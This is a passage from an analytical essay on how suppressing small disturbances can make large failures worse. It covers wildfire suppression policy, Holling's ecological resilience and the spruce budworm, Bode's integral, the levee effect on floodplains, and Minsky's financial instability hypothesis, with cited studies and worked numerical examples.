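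The Cedar Fire of 2003 was somewhat smaller than the 1889 fire by one estimate, but it destroyed 2,400 structures and killed 15 people, whereas the 1889 fire destroyed few buildings. Growth in the number of people and buildings exposed to fire can explain that difference without any change in fuel.

### Suppression in Catalonia

Suppression may even have reduced the share of burned area that came from large fires in the Mediterranean landscapes of north-eastern Spain. Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues (2013), in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, built a model of Catalonia from fire statistics for 1975 to 1988, when firefighting was weak. They used it to simulate 2000 to 2010, after crews had begun to analyse how each fire would behave and plan around it. About 43,000 hectares actually burned in that period, less than in any of their 100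 simulations without suppression.

In 20-year simulations, strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%. Fires over 500 hectares accounted for 82–85% of the burned area without suppression and 68–73% with it, contrary to the claim that suppression raises their share. The result differs from that of Kreider and colleagues partly because they looked at the largest 1% of fires instead of using a fixed size threshold. A fire that crews hold to 400 hectares no longer counts as one over 500 hectares, but some fires always make up the largest 1%, however small they are.

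These results are weak evidence about the effects of fuel accumulation, because twenty years is a short time for fuel to build up. The model also draws each year's potential burned area from the old statistics, so extra fuel cannot raise that total. Recently burned ground did help crews to stop fires, but relying on it alone reduced the burned area by only 9–11%. In the windy north-east of Catalonia, Brotons and colleagues reproduced the real fires without assuming any suppression, probably because wind-driven fires move too fast for crews to take advantage of recently burned ground.

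### Where the fuel argument fits

The fuel argument applies only to forests where frequent fires once cleared the ground without killing the large trees. Keeley and Zedler reject it for chaparral but accept it for the ponderosa pine forests of the Southwest and the longleaf pine forests of the Southeast.

| Vegetation | Typical fires without suppression | Fit with the fuel argument |
|---|---|---|
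| Ponderosa and longleaf pine, dry mixed-conifer forest | Frequent surface fires that most large trees survive | Good |
| Spruce–fir and lodgepole pine | Fires that kill whole stands, which then regrow | Poor, since severe fire is normal |
| Southern California chaparral | Intense fires, the largest often driven by wind | Poor, since young brush burns too |
| Catalan forest and shrubland | Mostly fires that kill whole stands | Unsettled, since the simulations are too short |

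Yellowstone's 1988 fires are a weak example of what suppression does because the park's most common tree is lodgepole pine. Malamud and colleagues nevertheless named their "Yellowstone effect" after these fires.

A fire deficit can also be local. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* reports that around most towns and villages in Canada's boreal forest, a smaller proportion of the forest has burned in the past 30 years than in the wider region. As a result, the older, more flammable forest is often close to people's homes.

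### From the 10 a.m. rule to full suppression in 2026

US policy has moved away from putting out every fire and back. Under the "10 a.m. rule" of 1935, crews had to extinguish each fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Chaney's *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns — sort of* (2026) traces the rule to catastrophic fires early in the 20th century and concludes that it backfired by leaving debris in the forests. In the decades after 1935, federal agencies came to accept managed fire, letting some wildfires burn under supervision.

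In April 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ordered a return to full suppression on the department's land. *Burgum's wildfire mandate* (Richards, 2026) reports that his memorandum presumed full suppression for "every wildfire". Later that month, the U.S. Forest Service's *Chief's 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) applied full suppression to every unplanned ignition in the national forests. The approach was not entirely new, since USDA's *Secretary of Agriculture Issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum* (2026) describes a strategy that the Forest Service would "continue". The Forest Service letter also calls fire a natural and necessary part of the landscape and keeps prescribed burning.

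The administration's main reason is to protect people, homes and infrastructure. Burgum also argued that small fires could grow rapidly in that year's dry conditions (Richards, 2026, *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*). Brian Fennessy, who heads the Interior Department's new Wildland Fire Service, challenged critics to name a place in the West where they would want fire on the ground. The Forest Service points to 2025, when the national forests had the most ignitions since 2016 but burned area was close to half the ten-year average.

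Critics make their case in *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly, reviving discredited policy* (2026), an Associated Press story in Outdoor News. David Calkin, a former Forest Service researcher, argued that no amount of effort can overcome the fire paradox. After three firefighters died in Colorado that June, Timothy Ingalsbee, a former firefighter, asked why crews should risk their lives for remote brush. Others pointed out that the four Interior agencies already extinguished 98% of their fires. Full suppression also puts out the fires that managers would have let burn, often because those fires were beneficial and posed little risk.

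The two sides are largely arguing about different periods. Letting a fire burn is most dangerous in a drought, so Fennessy's challenge is strong for the summer of 2026. Calkin's warning is about the fuel that will be there decades later. A low total in 2025 doesn't show which of them is right, because both would expect hard suppression to reduce burning at first. An agency could act on both arguments by suppressing every fire in dry years and letting more burn in wet ones, but not under a standing rule of full suppression.

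Koshmrl, Alonzo and colleagues (2026), in *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires*, discuss the change in firefighting policy alongside what their headline calls the West's worst fire season in years. For Oregon in 2026, OPB's *Fewer fires, record damage* (2026) reports 1,813 fires, compared with a recent average of about 2,100, and a record 2.1 million acres burned. Whole Community News' *Record-breaking fire season comes to a close* (2026) gives 2.5 million acres. The fuel argument predicts this pattern of fewer fires and more area burned, but drought also produces it, and both outlets cite a poor snowpack and lightning storms.

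The new orders cannot have added enough fuel to matter by that summer. At the rate Kreider and colleagues assumed, the amount of dead branches on the ground grows by about 0.3% a year. Selective removal does take effect within a single season, but it raises average severity while reducing the area burned, so it cannot explain a record acreage either.

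## Two meanings of stability in managed ecosystems

Managers have also tried to even out natural disturbances besides fire. Foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insects, hatcheries on the Pacific coast made salmon catches more predictable, and ranchers in Africa replaced passing herds of wild grazers with a constant number of cattle. The ecologist C. S. Holling argued that such control makes an ecosystem steadier from year to year but easier to push into collapse. To explain this, he distinguished two things that people call stability.

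### Fast return and easy tipping

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) used "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and "resilience" for its ability to absorb change and persist. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) renamed the first property "engineering resilience", defined as resistance to disturbance and speed of return to equilibrium. It renamed the second "ecological resilience", defined as the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to another state, such as from grassland to shrubland.

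A ball in a valley can have a great deal of one and little of the other. Let x be the ball's distance from the bottom, and suppose it moves according to

dx/dt = −kx(1 − x²/w²).

The number k sets how fast the ball rolls back after a small push, and w is the distance from the bottom to the rim. In a steep, narrow valley with k = 10 per year and w = 1, a small displacement halves in about 25 days. In a gentle, wide valley with k = 1 and w = 5, halving takes about eight months. But a push of 2 sends the ball in the narrow valley over the rim for good, while the ball in the wide valley rolls back. Someone who had seen only small pushes would think the narrow valley was safer.

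In many models the two properties decline together. *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) analyses an equation in which one slowly changing quantity both narrows the valley and slows the return. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* describes simulated landscapes that always recovered more slowly as harvesting approached the point of collapse. In such cases, slow recovery can serve as a warning. But if w shrank while k stayed the same in the example above, there would be no such warning, because the ball would still return from small pushes just as quickly.

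Some systems have only one stable state and return to it after any disturbance, so their ecological resilience has no limit to measure. It is often hard to tell whether a real ecosystem has a second stable state. Holling's 1973 examples include perch in Lake Windermere in England. Trapping cut their numbers drastically within three years, and in one basin they had not recovered long after trapping stopped in 1947, which seems to indicate a second state. Trout in Lake Michigan collapsed after the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, arrived, but they may have had a single stable state whose population level the lamprey lowered. Holling conceded that the examples were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully. Decades later, *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* still refers to "limited empirical evidence" for such shifts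 in real ecosystems.

### The spruce budworm

Holling's best-known case is the spruce budworm, a moth whose larvae eat the needles of fir and spruce. The moth is very rare for decades, then multiplies and kills most of the mature balsam fir. Holling counted six outbreaks in eastern Canada since the early 1700s. Birch and spruce suffer less, and without the outbreaks fir would crowd them out. The mixed forest persists, while the insect's numbers are highly unstable.

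Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, described the number of larvae per acre, B, with the equation

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²).

The first term is growth, which slows as B approaches K, the number of larvae the foliage can feed. The second is the number birds eat. Birds overlook larvae when larvae are rare and search for them once they are common, but eat at most β in total. They eat half that maximum when B equals α.

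As the trees grow, K and α rise in proportion to their branch area. The birds have more foliage to search, and β stays the same. With the values Ludwig and colleagues derived for New Brunswick, the equation has the following equilibria, in larvae per branch.

| Branch area, as a share of a full-grown forest's | Low equilibrium | Tipping point | Outbreak equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 5.4 | 330 |
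| 40% | 0.55 | 2.3 | 332 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 1.3 | 333 |
| 60% | none | none | 333 |

Below the tipping point, birds bring the number of larvae back down to a low equilibrium, and above it the larvae multiply until food runs short. In a young forest, the number of larvae must rise more than twentyfold to pass the tipping point. When branch area reaches half its maximum, a rise of about a third is enough, and soon afterwards the low equilibrium disappears. Once an outbreak has begun, the larvae return to the low equilibrium only when branch area has fallen to about 1.3% of its maximum, far below the level at which that equilibrium disappeared.

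Spraying holds the forest in an intermediate state. According to the model's equations for tree growth, trees can replace the foliage that larvae eat as long as there are fewer than about 118 larvae per branch. At outbreak levels, the trees die. If insecticide keeps the number at 60, the forest settles at about 85% of its full branch area, far above the level at which birds can no longer control the larvae. If the spraying stops, the larvae multiply to more than 330 per branch. Ludwig and colleagues identified this balance of many insects and much foliage with the "perpetual outbreak" that people had observed in sprayed New Brunswick forests.

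An unsprayed stand would have had an outbreak too, so spraying mainly postpones the loss for any one stand. Whether it makes the largest outbreaks worse depends on area. Holling argued that spraying left partly protected foliage over larger and more uniform areas, so that an outbreak could kill more trees than ever before. *A model of an Outbreak*, a teaching page, gives the defoliated area as 10 million hectares around 1910, 25 million around 1940 and 55 million around 1970. The outbreaks became larger, but the first increase came before the spraying of the 1950s and 1960s, so the record does not settle whether Holling was right.

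According to the same page, a closely related budworm model leaves out parasites and disease. Ludwig and colleagues also took many of their values from a detailed computer simulation, which they used as a stand-in for the real forest. Their equations produce outbreaks much like the simulation's, but this similarity is therefore not independent confirmation.

### The pathology of natural resource management

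Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, built a general theory from such cases. By "pathology" they mean the loss of resilience that follows when managers reduce a system's natural range of variation. The theory has several premises, and each needs separate evidence.

An agency that tries to hold something steady, such as insect numbers or fish yield, succeeds at first. Holling and Meffe argue that this approach assumes the problem is clearly defined and fairly simple, with effects roughly proportional to causes.

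The second premise is that the steadier ecosystem becomes less resilient. In the savannas of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze hard and then move on. Hard grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the pauses favoured faster-growing grasses that don't. Ranchers kept cattle at a constant, moderate density, which always favoured the fast growers. The land produced more until a drought came, and then shrubs could take over.

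Holling went further and concluded that reducing variation "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part of a system under control. The evidence was the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive, which is about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded water animals, and 20°C for warm-blooded animals, which regulate their temperature tightly. Three groups that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for "inevitably". Birds and mammals also flourish, as Holling acknowledged. A smaller change in internal temperature kills a mammal than a lizard, but a mammal's temperature changes much less. Holling attributed this success to five overlapping means of control, including sweating and generating heat, whereas a resource agency often relies on one.

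The third premise is that success changes the agency. Holling and Meffe argue that agencies drop research and monitoring, concentrate on making control cheaper and lose touch with the ecosystem. Finally, users come to depend on the control. Spraying encouraged companies to build more pulp mills. On the Pacific coast, larger and steadier catches from hatcheries drew in more fishing boats, which wiped out many of the less productive wild salmon stocks. The industry then relied on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity began to fall as ocean conditions changed. Exposure could grow in this way even if the ecosystem had lost no resilience.

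New Brunswick's crisis in the late 1970s was a shortage of wood. Spraying was becoming more expensive, and past harvests and years of moderate insect damage had run down the stock, but agency staff had believed that spraying controlled the damage cheaply and that there was plenty of timber. An inventory showed that the forest could not supply the existing mills. A new law then changed how the province licensed and managed its forests, and Holling came to see the pathology as a temporary phase that a crisis can end.

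Holling and others later generalized this history into an "adaptive cycle" of growth, rigidity, collapse and renewal, which they applied to institutions as well as ecosystems. The evidence that this cycle is universal is weak. It consists largely of case histories, and cases chosen because something collapsed cannot show how often control leads to collapse. The terms are also loose enough to fit many outcomes. *The Pathology of Command and Control* says that even the founding works state the theory inconsistently and informally, which hampers attempts to test it. Resilience is also hard to measure. Holling wrote in 1973 that measuring it directly would take immense knowledge of a system, and proposed estimating the probability of extinction instead. Resilience also depends on what people want to preserve, since a budworm outbreak destroys it if the goal is a green forest every year but maintains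 it if the goal is a mixed forest over centuries.

### Smoothing out the short term

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) examines the second premise in three mathematical models. A "safe operating space" is the range of conditions in which a system is unlikely to cross a known threshold. In each model a manager tries to reduce variation over two to four years, the period that matters for budgets and elections.

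In one model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flows in each year, turns murky with algae above 1.84 grams, and cycles between the two states at loads in between. The model's manager slightly adjusts discharges from a sewage plant to offset recent shocks. These adjustments shrink fluctuations lasting less than about six years but enlarge longer ones, and the lake leaves its clear state at lower phosphorus loads than it would without them. They change only the pattern of shocks, not the parameters that govern the lake.

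In the second model, a fish population collapsed at lower harvest rates when the manager smoothed either the environmental shocks or the catch. Smoothing the catch also raised the average harvest a little, so that version doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of catching more fish. In the third model, a rancher cleared woody plants so that the amount of grass stayed steady from year to year, and the grass collapsed at a cattle density it could otherwise have supported. When the rancher instead reduced the slow fluctuations and let the fast ones grow, grass stayed plentiful at every cattle density tested.

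Slow fluctuations are more dangerous because their effects add up. A good year largely offsets a bad one before it, but five bad years in a row can push a population past its threshold. *Should I stay or should I go?* finds a similar trade-off in a model of hunter-gatherers, who steady their food supply in the short run by moving between habitats.

These results support the tail claim, since collapse comes sooner or at lower pressure. They don't establish the loss claim, because steady supplies have value, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that the balance depends on how much weight people give them. All three models also have thresholds built in, and their managers follow particular smoothing rules, so the models are good evidence that smoothing can backfire but not of how often it does.

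### Bode's integral

Carpenter and colleagues compare the lake's response to a theorem from control engineering named after Hendrik Bode. As a simple example, suppose random shocks push a fishery's catch above or below its average. To soften the change after an unusual year, the agency carries 60% of each shock over into the next year. If the catch is 10 tonnes high one year, it is 6 tonnes high the next, plus or minus the new shock.

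When good and bad years alternate, the carry-over offsets most of each new shock, so a swing of 10 tonnes shrinks to 4. In a run of bad years, the carry-over adds to each new shock, so a shortfall of 10 tonnes grows to 16. Fluctuations with a period shorter than about 3.4 years shrink, and longer ones grow. The variance of year-to-year changes in the catch falls by 24%, but the variance of the catch itself rises by 36%.

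Let S(ω) be the size of a fluctuation with control divided by its size without control, at frequency ω. A value below 1 means that control reduces the fluctuation. Bode's integral is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

taken over all frequencies from zero upwards. For yearly decisions, as in the fishery, it runs only up to the fastest possible cycle, which takes two years. The logarithm is negative wherever control reduces fluctuations, so it has to be positive somewhere else. Carpenter and colleagues borrow an image from the engineer Gunter Stein, of dirt in a box: shovelling it away from one spot piles it up at another.

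The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The system is linear, meaning that its response is proportional to the disturbance, and its rules do not change over time.
- The controller works by feedback, and the system is stable with the controller running.
- The combined response of system and controller fades fast enough at high frequencies, at least in proportion to 1/ω². With yearly decisions, a delay of one year is enough.
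- The system and the controller, before anyone connects them in a loop, are each stable. If either is unstable, the integral is greater than zero and the trade-off is worse.

Even then, the total variance can fall, because the theorem fixes only the average of a logarithm. A controller can cut fluctuations to a tenth of their size in one band of frequencies by letting them grow 26% across a band ten times as wide. If few shocks occur in the wider band, the controller removes much more variance than it adds, which is why thermostats are useful. The fishery did badly because its shocks were spread evenly over all frequencies.

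Ecosystems with tipping points are nonlinear, so they fail the first condition. Carpenter and colleagues say that no theory as complete and clear exists for nonlinear systems, and they offer the lake only as an analogy. The theorem also could not explain a collapse by itself, because a stable linear system has a single equilibrium and always returns to it. Smoothing endangers the lake because it shifts variation towards slow fluctuations, which resembles Bode's trade-off, and because the lake has a threshold that those fluctuations can cross.

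The trade-off also applies only to feedback, in which a manager reacts to what has already happened. Farmers who spread less fertilizer reduce the phosphorus shocks themselves, which can make both fast and slow fluctuations smaller. The theorem does not require an increase elsewhere in that case.

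## Levees and building on protected floodplains

In Holling's examples, control made the ecosystem itself easier to push into a different state. A levee is an earth bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. In what is known as the levee effect, people build on that land because it seems safe, which can make floods costlier even if the river never changes.

The American geographer Gilbert White described this problem in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, a dissertation the University of Chicago published in 1945. According to an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, White showed that flood-control works sometimes fail, and that they can increase the damage when unsuspecting people settle and invest in the land behind them. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD* gives his best-known line as "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts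 of man."

The broader "safe development paradox" covers insurance and other protective measures as well as levees. Burby (2006) argued in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make hazardous areas safer. As worded, this claim is about rare, extreme losses, not average losses.

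Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh, suffered such a catastrophe. New levees went up around it in 1964, and many people moved in. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died, according to *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020). Without the levees, the cyclone would still have come, but fewer people would have been living in its path. Protection can also lead residents to prepare less, much as drivers may take more risks in safer cars.

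### When a levee raises expected loss

Suppose a town has a 0.1 chance of a flood each year and each flood costs 10, so the expected loss is 1 a year. A levee cuts the chance to 0.01 and the expected loss to 0.1. People then build behind the levee until a flood would cost 15. The expected loss rises to 0.15, which is still 85% lower than without the levee.

The worst flood now costs 15 instead of 10, so the tail claim is true here. The loss claim is false, and would remain false unless a flood cost ten times as much as it would have without the levee.

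Levees can also raise flood levels by keeping a river from spreading over its floodplain. *Socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa, which found that levees had raised flood levels considerably. Higher water flows over the levee more often and does more damage when it gets through.

| Case | Yearly chance of a flood | Cost of a flood | Expected yearly loss |
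|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Levee, no extra building | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Levee, building adds half to the cost | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| The same building, and deeper water doubles the damage | 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 |
| The same building and damage, and water tops the levee twice as often | 0.02 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Levee, ten times as much to lose, no deeper water | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

In general, suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from p₀ to p₁, while extra building multiplies the cost of a flood by e and deeper water multiplies it by d. Expected loss rises only if

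e × d > p₀/p₁.

If deeper water doubles both the damage and the chance of overtopping, the levee raises expected loss once there is more than 2.5 times as much to lose, rather than ten times as much.

Whether a levee is worthwhile depends on its cost and the benefits of using the land, as well as expected flood losses. It also depends on where the new houses would otherwise have been built, because their owners may be safer behind the levee than on another floodplain without one.

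### How a town forgets

In 2013, Di Baldassarre and colleagues published a model in which levees, settlement and the memory of floods affect one another. In *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015), Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues used a simpler version to compare two imaginary societies. The "technological" society raises its levees after each flood, while the "green" society never builds any and copes by moving away from the river.

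Let W be the height in metres that the river would reach without levees, and H the height of the levees. The levees push the water up to W + 0.2H, and it floods the land only if this is more than H. The flood then destroys a fraction F of what is there:

F = 1 − exp(−(W + 0.2H)/10).

The total loss is F times the population density D, which runs from 0 to 1. Each flood adds this loss to the society's memory M, which fades at 6% a year and so halves in about 12 years. Density drifts towards 1/(1 + 5M), so people keep away from the river while they remember the last flood and return as they forget. After a flood, the technological society raises its levees by 1.1 times how far the water rose above them.

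In one example, a 5-metre levee raises the water by 1 metre, so a river that would have reached 4 metres now reaches the top. A river that would have reached 4.5 metres rises to 5.5 and destroys 42% of what is behind the levee, compared with 36% if there were no levee. Settlement density makes a larger difference. A society that floods often might have a memory of 0.2 and a density of 0.5, and so lose 18% of the maximum possible. If density has risen to 0.9 during a long period without floods behind the levee, the loss is 38%.

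Di Baldassarre and colleagues simulated both societies over 150 years of rising floods. The technological society had no flood damage between 1955 and 2045, but in 2048 the river topped the levees and the society lost about 70%. The green society flooded more often but never lost more than about 25% at once. The technological society's losses grew when the researchers made memory fade faster, and it coped better when memory faded more slowly.

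This supports the tail claim but does not settle the loss claim, because five floods that each cause a 15% loss do more total damage than one that causes a 70% loss. Di Baldassarre and colleagues emphasize the single large loss partly because a study of historical disasters found that recovery takes much longer once losses exceed 60%. If that finding is right, one huge flood could be worse than several small ones with the same total loss.

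The 2013 version also tracks wealth, and in it the effect of levees on a town's growth depends on how durable they are. In one set of runs, levees lost half their height in 200 years, and a town that could build them cheaply grew less than a town that could never afford them. In another set, levees lost only 5%, and the town with cheap levees grew the most. In both sets, the town with cheap levees had rare, severe floods.

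Some evidence supports the role of memory. In a survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas, which Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite, 90% named past floods as the main reason for their awareness of the risk, and 5% mentioned official information. The Meuse flooded in 1993 and again, to a similar level, in 1995, and the second flood did much less damage. But the team concedes that memory is more complicated in reality than in their model, because newspapers and campaigners can keep a risk in view between floods. They also propose judging such models partly by whether they reproduce the levee effect, which is a weak test of a model whose equations already have people moving towards the river as they forget.

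### Building behind American levees

The best estimate of how much housebuilding levees attract comes from a US study, *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022). It compared the change in housebuilding after new levees were built with the change over the same period in areas without levees. New levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect weakened but was still detectable decades later.

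That is a large effect, but it takes a long time to cancel the benefit of a good levee. Suppose the number of houses on a floodplain would grow by 2% a year without a levee and grows by 3% with one. After 50 years there are about 63% more houses than without the levee. If the levee cuts the chance of a flood tenfold, as in the example above, the extra houses would take about 236 years to raise expected loss above what it would be without the levee, or 165 years if deeper water also doubles the damage. A weak levee that only halves the chance of a flood would reach that point after about 71 years, or almost at once if deeper water doubled the damage.

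Some of the extra building might have happened without the levees. Governments have good reason to put levees where they expect a town to grow, since there will be more to protect. Comparing changes over time controls for lasting differences between places, such as distance from a city, but not for a boom that was about to begin when the levee was built.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, compared each protected floodplain with the county around it. They combined records of thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-use data, aligned by the year of construction. After the levees were built, urban growth sped up more on the protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties, especially in the central and western states. In some counties, though, growth slowed after a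 levee was built. The comparison also cannot rule out that officials built a levee because developers already had plans for that floodplain.

Over time the effect weakened and then reversed, which Ding, Lin and colleagues think may be due to regulation. Slower building does not remove the houses already there. The researchers also caution that they measured urban growth, not flood risk.

American flood rules can make it easier to build behind a levee. In areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, known as the 100-year floodplain, federal rules restrict building and require many owners to buy flood insurance. In *Unnatural Disaster*, a 2008 article, Larry Buss of the Army Corps of Engineers explains that these controls stop applying behind a levee that meets the insurance programme's requirements. Builders can then treat the land as if it were not a floodplain. Even if the levee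 holds back every flood up to the 1% level, there is about a 26% chance of a larger one during a 30-year mortgage.

Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, studied homes in eight US cities before and after levee construction. Levees were associated with an increase in the value of homes at risk. They also left owners more vulnerable, because official approval of a levee ended the requirement to buy insurance. These owners may be less prepared because the government has told them they don't need insurance, rather than because they are complacent. Insurance itself creates moral hazard if its price is too low to reflect the risk.

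### Building beside the line on the map

Flood maps may also influence where people build. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024), Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues measured developed land in 2,330 US counties by its distance from the edge of the mapped 100-year floodplain. In 2019, 24% of developed land was outside the floodplain but within 250 metres of its edge. In that strip, 15% of the land was developed, compared with 6% of land inside the floodplain and 4% of land over 2 kilometres away.

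Sanchez suggests a reason in NC State's *How We Classify Flood Risk*. Owners just outside the floodplain boundary are near the water but don't have to buy flood insurance or meet strict building standards, and they may assume they face no risk.

A simpler possible explanation for the pattern is that towns grew up beside rivers long before anyone mapped the floodplains. Growth rates fit this explanation better. Between 2001 and 2019, developed land increased by 18% in the strip beside the line and by 17–20% at every other distance outside the floodplain. If the line were attracting new building, developed land should have grown faster in the strip than farther away. Inside the floodplain, it grew by only 13%, so the rules may have discouraged some building there. Comparing places before and after they received a map would be a better test, but Sanchez and colleagues did not do this.

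Their simulation of growth to 2060 is more worrying. It projects that developed land will increase by 18% inside the floodplain and by 7–8% outside it if current trends continue.

### Two banks of the Jamuna

In the 1960s the government built a levee along the right bank of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh and left the other bank open, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Ferdous and colleagues compared a rural area on one bank with a rural area on the other. They also compared Sirajganj and Gaibandha, two towns on the protected side. Sirajganj has had a stronger levee since the 1990s, while Gaibandha's is relatively weak.

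The two towns grew at similar rates before the levee was built, but Sirajganj grew much faster afterwards. Ferdous and colleagues also compared two other districts over about 30 years. The protected district has 1,730 people per square kilometre and has been adding 22 a year, while the unprotected one has 1,100 and has been adding 10. At those rates, density rose by about 62% in the protected district and 38% in the unprotected one. The protected district therefore ended the period with about 18% more people than if it had grown at the unprotected district's rate, far short of a tenfold increase.

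In 2017 the river reached a record height and flooded similar proportions of the protected and unprotected land. In the countryside, 3 people per 100,000 died on the protected side and 1 per 100,000 on the unprotected side. The rate was 2 per 100,000 in Sirajganj and 1 per 100,000 in Gaibandha. Ferdous and colleagues suggest that people prepared less because protection had made them complacent.

These rates are based on very few deaths. They imply, given the populations of the four areas, about three deaths in each of the better-protected areas and about one in each of the others, so a single capsized boat could have reversed the result. The areas also differ in literacy and access to electricity, and the researchers did not know how many people lived on the parts that flooded. They advise caution and note that migration or a lack of other places to live may explain some of the population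 growth.

The protected areas also suffer less damage from ordinary floods, and their economies have grown more. Ferdous and colleagues did not add up the losses from ordinary and extreme floods, so their study does not test the claim about losses.

### What the reviewed studies measured

Few studies have tested the levee effect. *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies published between 2001 and November 2025. About 70% reported conclusive evidence of the levee effect or the safe development paradox, and 5% found that the effect was absent or had been offset.

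The 70% figure is less decisive than it sounds. Fusinato and colleagues define the paradox as protection that increases risk, but the supporting studies found more building in protected areas, less preparedness, more damage from rare, extreme floods, or some combination of these. Each of these could be true of the town in the example above, even though its levee cut expected loss by 85%. Researchers may also have chosen places where they already suspected a levee effect.

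Fusinato and colleagues similarly argue that a growing population behind a levee cannot by itself confirm the paradox, because residents may also have become better prepared. Of the 56 studies, 24 looked only at exposure, and the proportion was higher among those from 2024 and 2025. Yet the review's percentages imply that at least seven of the 24 exposure-only studies were among those with "conclusive" evidence.

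### Very high standards of protection

The claim that levees increase expected losses is least plausible where protection is strongest. Di Baldassarre and colleagues write that Dutch flood defences make the probability of a flood nearly zero, but warn that a flood there could be devastating. If dikes cut the yearly chance of a flood from 0.1 to 0.0001, expected losses would rise only if new building and deeper water together made a flood more than a thousand times as costly.

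A country can also tighten its flood protection standards as more is built on its floodplains. If it halves the chance of a flood each time the value at risk doubles, the expected loss stays the same, although the worst flood still becomes twice as costly. But each improvement may attract more building, which then requires still higher dikes.

The Netherlands and California have begun to move away from continually raising levees. Along some stretches of river, they have removed or lowered levees to let high water spread. This can reduce nearby flood depths, but only as long as the reopened land stays free of houses.

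## Minsky's hypothesis: calm markets and rising debt

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that after years without defaults, borrowers and lenders take on more and more debt, until a setback they could once have absorbed leaves many of them unable to pay. People similarly build behind a levee after years without a flood. Minsky's argument applies whether the calm came from a government suppressing small failures or from the economy doing well.

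### Three kinds of finance

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by which payments their income can cover. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and principal out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, and so needs a new loan whenever an old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay even the interest without selling assets or borrowing more. Despite the name, Ponzi finance need not involve fraud.

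Suppose a landlord's building brings in 100 a year. The landlord owes 500 at 6% and repays 50 of the principal each year, so payments start at 80. After several good years, the 20 left over after payments looks like wasted borrowing capacity. The landlord switches to a loan of 1,200, which the bank renews every year, and pays only the interest. After more good years, the building is worth 2,200 and the landlord owes 2,000. Interest is now 120, which is 20 more than the building brings in, so the debt grows by 20 a year. This seems harmless while the building gains more than that in value.

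| Debt | Principal due this year | Interest at 6% | Kind of finance at 6% | Interest at 9% | Kind of finance at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 30 | Hedge | 45 | Hedge |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 72 | Speculative | 108 | Ponzi |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 120 | Ponzi | 180 | Ponzi, with a larger shortfall |

If the interest rate rises to 9%, the landlord who owes 500 can still pay. The one who owes 1,200 becomes a Ponzi borrower without borrowing more. The one who owes 2,000 is short by 80 a year, and a 10% fall in the building's price would leave it worth less than the debt. Minsky describes the same sequence across a whole economy when the authorities tighten credit to fight inflation. Speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, existing Ponzi borrowers lose their net worth, and forced sales are likely to make asset prices collapse.

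Minsky states the hypothesis as two theorems but doesn't prove them in the paper. The first is that an economy is stable under some mixes of finance and unstable under others. The second is that long prosperity moves it from the stable mixes to the unstable ones. One reason for this shift is that banks profit from lending and keep inventing new kinds of debt. Another is that, in Minsky's simplest model, total profits equal total investment. When firms borrow to invest, they raise the profits from which they and other firms repay their debts, so the loans look sound as long as the investment continues.

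### How lower volatility permits more debt

Rules meant to control risk can produce the same drift. Many financial firms limit their borrowing according to volatility, the typical size of price swings, measured as the standard deviation of returns. Suppose a bank must hold equity (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) equal to 2.33 times the volatility of its assets. If returns follow a bell curve, losses exceed that amount about 1% of the time.

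When volatility is 2%, equity must be at least 4.7% of assets. A bank with equity of 100 can then hold assets of about 2,146, a leverage of about 21. If measured volatility falls to 1%, the same equity supports assets of about 4,292, and leverage rises to 43. A 2.3% fall in asset values would then wipe out the bank's equity, compared with 4.7% before.

If the assets really have become half as volatile, the bank is no more likely to fail than before. But if the calm is temporary and true volatility is still 2%, the chance of losing all the equity rises from 1% to about 12%.

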